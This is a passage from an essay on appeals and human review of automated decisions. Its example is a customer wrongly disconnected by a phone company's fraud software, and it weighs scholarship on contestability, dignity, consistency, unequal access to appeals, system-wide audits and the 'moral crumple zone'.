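| An employee reconnects her as an exception | Yes | Yes | No, he stays cut off |
| The company stops disconnecting people for short calls alone, and reconnects everyone it cut off for that reason | No | Yes | Yes |

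The last response is best for honest customers, although it also reconnects some spammers. But to choose it, the company would have to know that it was cutting off honest people, and it might learn that only from someone like Ruth.

### The case for a hearing

The best reason to let Ruth speak to a person is that the call records don't include her explanation. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls the ideal behind this "individual justice", which means assessing each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal.

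Binns's earlier paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), explains why better software would not be enough. A model gives everyone with the same recorded features the same result. More data would put Ruth in a smaller group, but her result would still depend on what other people in that group had done. An employee, by contrast, can ask her why she made the calls.

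Human judgement may be less individual than this suggests. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees that use only a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If Ruth's reviewer looks only at the number of calls and the age of her account, she gets no more individual justice than she got from the software. Binns's argument therefore supports a review only if the reviewer considers Ruth's reason.

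Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, base the case for a hearing on due process, the legal tradition that people should be able to answer a decision against them. They want an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems. Such a right could be purely procedural, which would get Ruth a hearing, or it could also be substantive and limit what the company may decide. For example, it might forbid the company to disconnect anyone without evidence that at least one call was fraudulent, and then Ruth would probably win.

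In *From digital rights to international human rights*, Shany thinks a right to a human decision-maker is becoming a human right. He lists the concerns lawmakers have cited in support of it, including arbitrary use of power, lack of accountability, and the indignity of a decision based on a person's "data shadow" and made without empathy.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) rejects a general right to have a human decide. He doubts that people keep more dignity before a human than before a machine, because a human decision-maker may be hurried or hostile, and the person has to reveal her troubles to a powerful stranger. Ruth, for example, may not want to tell a call centre about her father's dementia. Huq also suspects that people want a human partly because that is what they are used to. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a sympathetic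 review of his article, likewise suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

The point about dignity is a good argument against forcing Ruth to explain herself to someone, but a weak argument against giving her the option. A company could let her choose between an automated identity check and a conversation.

### Do people feel more fairly treated?

Experiments suggest that people see a process as fairer when it allows appeals, but the results on human involvement are mixed. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people descriptions of a fictional loan process, for either a holiday or a home. The descriptions varied in whether applicants got an explanation, whether a human checked the algorithm for mistakes, and whether applicants could contest the result.

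The right to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had either effect. In a more exploratory analysis, they found that oversight may have made the process seem less consistent and more biased. Participants could also rate their influence over the result as low when they had a right to appeal.

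In a larger study, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) found that people care a great deal about human involvement. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems with randomly varied features. Each person made eight choices.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that a job seeker chose it |
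|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 percentage points |
| A human decides, with AI screening or suggestions | 27.2 points |
| A human looks again after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 points |

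The two studies' results may differ because the human had a different role in each. In Wang and colleagues' study, the human made the decision, while in the loan study the human only looked for the algorithm's mistakes. Job seekers also compared two systems side by side, which makes any difference easy to notice. Neither study involved a phone company or a real decision about the participants, so the results are only a rough guide to how Ruth would feel.

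### When feeling heard hides a mistake

Wang and colleagues also tested whether people want an appeal only to correct mistakes. People valued an appeal almost equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they wanted it only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. The results were similar for the bias audit and for the option to ask for a human from the start, though the latter did not pass the same statistical test.

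People may value an appeal partly for its own sake, as a sign of respect. But participants were told only that a human would look again, not how often the second look succeeded, so they may have assumed that it worked well. In that case, a company could gain much of the goodwill that comes with an appeal even if its reviewers never changed a decision.

*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) points out that people's sense of fairness can rest on a wrong idea of how a system works. Suppose an employee with no authority to reverse Ruth's disconnection listens to her for twenty minutes, apologizes and upholds it. Ruth might feel better treated than another company's customer whose number was restored in five minutes without an apology.

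That feeling can affect what people do. Huq describes research that found people are more likely to obey the law after they have had a chance to speak to an official, though other researchers have challenged this finding. If a sympathetic call has a similar effect on Ruth, she may accept the result and never go to an outside dispute scheme, where she might have won.

The hearing still has value. Even if Ruth had been sending spam, she would be entitled to know the company's case against her and to answer it. But customers' satisfaction with an appeals process is very weak evidence that its decisions are right, and a company should not rely on it instead of checking the decisions.

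### Exceptions and equal treatment

The employee who reconnects Ruth corrects her result, but the courier is still without a phone. Binns identifies this as a problem with adding human judgement to automated decisions, because individual justice is unequally distributed if only some people receive that judgement. Two reviewers might also disagree, since one could accept Ruth's story immediately while another might demand a police report.

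Huq's main example of the effects of discretion comes from American criminal courts. Federal judges once had to follow sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Differences in sentencing between judges then grew sharply. One study Huq cites found that they had doubled, so that a defendant assigned to a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer. Some studies also found wider racial disparities.

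This is good evidence that discretion can reduce consistency, but it is less clear whether it applies to appeals. The judges gained discretion over every sentence, whereas Ruth's reviewer sees only the cases that customers challenge. Some variation between sentences could also reflect relevant differences between offenders. Huq doubts this, and the racial disparities make better judgement a less likely explanation for the change.

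Huq also asks why a reviewer should consider new facts at all. A driver's reasons are irrelevant under a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, but they matter under an order to "drive reasonably". Similarly, if Ruth's contract allows the company to disconnect anyone who makes more than 100 short calls in a day, her father's disappearance is irrelevant, but her explanation could decide the case if the contract allows disconnection only for spam. A company can therefore make its appeals almost useless by the way it words its terms, without changing its reviewers.

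A rule that works well on average may not fit a particular person, and nobody can list the exceptions in advance. Cen and Raghavan (2022) therefore argue, in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, that a decision-maker should take care to check that the person is not an exception before applying the rule. How much care depends on how closely the rule fits individuals, how uncertain its result is and how much harm a mistake would cause. They compare this to a 1976 ruling in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court had to consider the individual offender and the crime.

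Losing phone service is far less serious, but the same reasoning supports contacting Ruth before disconnecting her. Sending her a warning or blocking only her outgoing calls would need less justification than disconnecting her. The company would owe her this care before it acted, so she would not have to prove a mistake first.

Cen and Raghavan also explain why mistakes by software can be worse than equally frequent mistakes by people. People err in different ways, so an applicant one employer overlooks may impress another. But if several phone companies bought the same fraud software, it might cut Ruth off at each of them.

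In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object more broadly to the idea that machines should replace people because people decide badly. They argue that decisions about humans involve special emotional and moral considerations. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a daughter searching for her father deserves the benefit of the doubt. But a tired employee with a target to meet may still make that judgement badly.

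Turning a good exception into a rule can reduce the conflict. After reconnecting Ruth, the company could stop treating short calls to hospitals and hotels as suspicious. Other people searching for a relative would then get the same treatment without appealing. Spammers might learn to mix in some hospital numbers, so the company would have to keep checking whether the new rule worked. The courier, who rang private homes, would need a different exception.

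### Who benefits from appeals?

Huq's most serious objection is that customers who are wrong can appeal too, and a reviewer can't always tell them from customers who are right. Defenders of human review usually imagine someone like Ruth, who is right and can prove it, but a spammer could also claim to have a missing father.

Huq expects wealth, education and social class to influence who appeals. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he applies this to school exam results that an algorithm predicted during the pandemic. If the predictions favoured wealthy schools, appeals could make the bias worse. Wealthy families would be better at challenging low grades, including correct ones, and their children's inflated grades would stand because nobody appeals a grade that is too high.

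This prediction is plausible, but Huq does not support it with figures on who appealed. The appeal rates that platforms and insurers publish mostly don't show customers' income, education or language either. There is clearer evidence that firms sometimes reserve extra human review for prominent people. Under its "cross-check" programme, for example, Meta has given posts by celebrities and politicians extra review before deciding whether to remove them.

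An invented example shows how unequal access could matter. A phone company wrongly disconnects 1,000 customers. Half of them find it easy to appeal, and 40% of this group do. The other half have less time, weaker English or less confidence, and only 10% of them appeal. Reviewers treat both groups equally, reconnecting 80% of those who appeal in each.

| | Wrongly disconnected | Appeal | Reconnected | Still disconnected |
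|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who find it easy to appeal | 500 | 200 | 160 | 340 |
| Customers who find it hard | 500 | 50 | 40 | 460 |

The software's mistakes affected both groups equally, but after the appeals the second group has 35% more people without a phone than the first. Even so, abolishing appeals would leave 200 more honest people disconnected, including 40 from the group that already does worse. The inequality is a much better reason to make appeals easier, and to add other safeguards, than to abolish them.

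### Correcting decisions nobody appealed

The company could instead look for everyone affected by the same mistake. Suppose it searches for numbers it disconnected only for making short calls, with no complaints from the people called. It finds 900 numbers, 200 belonging to spammers and 700 to honest customers, with 350 of those customers in each group. If it reconnects all 900, only 150 honest customers in each group remain cut off, and nobody has had to appeal.

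The drawback is that 200 spammers can make calls again until the company catches them. The company could reduce this harm by asking all 900 customers for an explanation first, but the people who find it hard to appeal would probably also be less likely to reply.

Huq prefers this kind of system-wide correction. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, which a regulator would enforce mainly through mandatory audits. An auditor would check how often the fraud software cuts off honest people, whether it harms some groups more than others, and whether a better system is available. Huq points to MiDAS, which Michigan used from 2013 to 2015 to detect unemployment fraud. It flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of those flags (some 34,000) were false. Individual appeals would have been a very poor way to deal with a fault on that scale.

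When staff worked with MiDAS, about 44% of the fraud findings were false, which Huq says is little better than flipping a coin. The software alone had about twice that error rate, so human involvement may have helped considerably, unless staff received easier cases. Even if it did, a 44% error rate was too high for the system to be in use.

Huq's view is hardest to defend to Ruth if the audit finds that the software is good. He argues that a mistake in one case doesn't by itself show that anyone has wronged her unless the system was flawed, since even criminal courts accept that they will convict some innocent people. But criminal courts also allow appeals, because a sound system can get a case wrong. Ruth can accept that no fraud detector is perfect and still object when the company refuses to read evidence that would correct its mistake.

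Huq replies that reviewing cases one by one takes resources away from improving the system and may delay a proper repair. That could be a real problem for a small firm or an overstretched public agency. The argument is less convincing for a large phone company, which might need only a few full-time reviewers for its appeals.

A challenge to one decision can also uncover errors affecting many others, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes about government AI. An auditor who sees only that the software flags 0.2% of honest customers might not discover that these customers include couriers and people looking for missing relatives. Ruth's appeal would reveal this if someone at the company looked for similar cases.

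Other proposals fall between an audit and a personal appeal. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for forms of group right to contest AI systems. A couriers' union could then challenge the rule about short calls for all its members, including those who would never complain alone. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right in Article 22 has neither ensured accurate decisions nor protected dignity. He wants people involved "before, after, and above the loop". At Ruth's company, this could mean that staff approve the grounds for disconnection in advance, hear appeals afterwards and can withdraw the software.

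### Who takes the blame?

Suppose the company had an employee confirm Ruth's disconnection. The employee had one minute, saw a fraud score of 97 out of 100 and clicked "approve". That evening a hospital found Ruth's father but could not reach her by phone. When Ruth complained, the company replied that a trained employee had made the decision and had received a warning.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this kind of arrangement a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019), after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The human operator takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Green makes a similar complaint about human oversight of government algorithms.

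By this argument, adding a reviewer can make the company's conduct less fair even if it doesn't change any decisions. Ruth gets an apology from the wrong person, an employee is punished for following the score she was expected to follow, and the manager who allowed one minute per case has no reason to change anything.

The opposite worry is that without a named decision-maker, nobody will take responsibility for the mistake. The fraud team may blame the software supplier, and the supplier may blame the company's settings. Shany gives lack of accountability as one reason for a right to a human decision-maker. If Ruth has the decision-maker's name, she knows whom to ask for reasons, and the company can't easily claim that nobody decided.

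These positions conflict less if the company makes one person responsible for responding to Ruth and another responsible for the system. The reviewer can fairly be held responsible for what she controlled, such as whether she read Ruth's explanation and recorded an honest reason. A senior manager should be responsible for the time allowed per case, the threshold for disconnection and the decision to use the software. The company should pay any compensation owed to Ruth, whichever of them made the mistake.

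Telenor's promise to make a trained human accountable for important AI-driven decisions could therefore help customers if that person is a manager who can change the system and fix the cause of their problem. It could do harm if the person is the employee with one minute per case, because the company would only be choosing in advance whom to blame.
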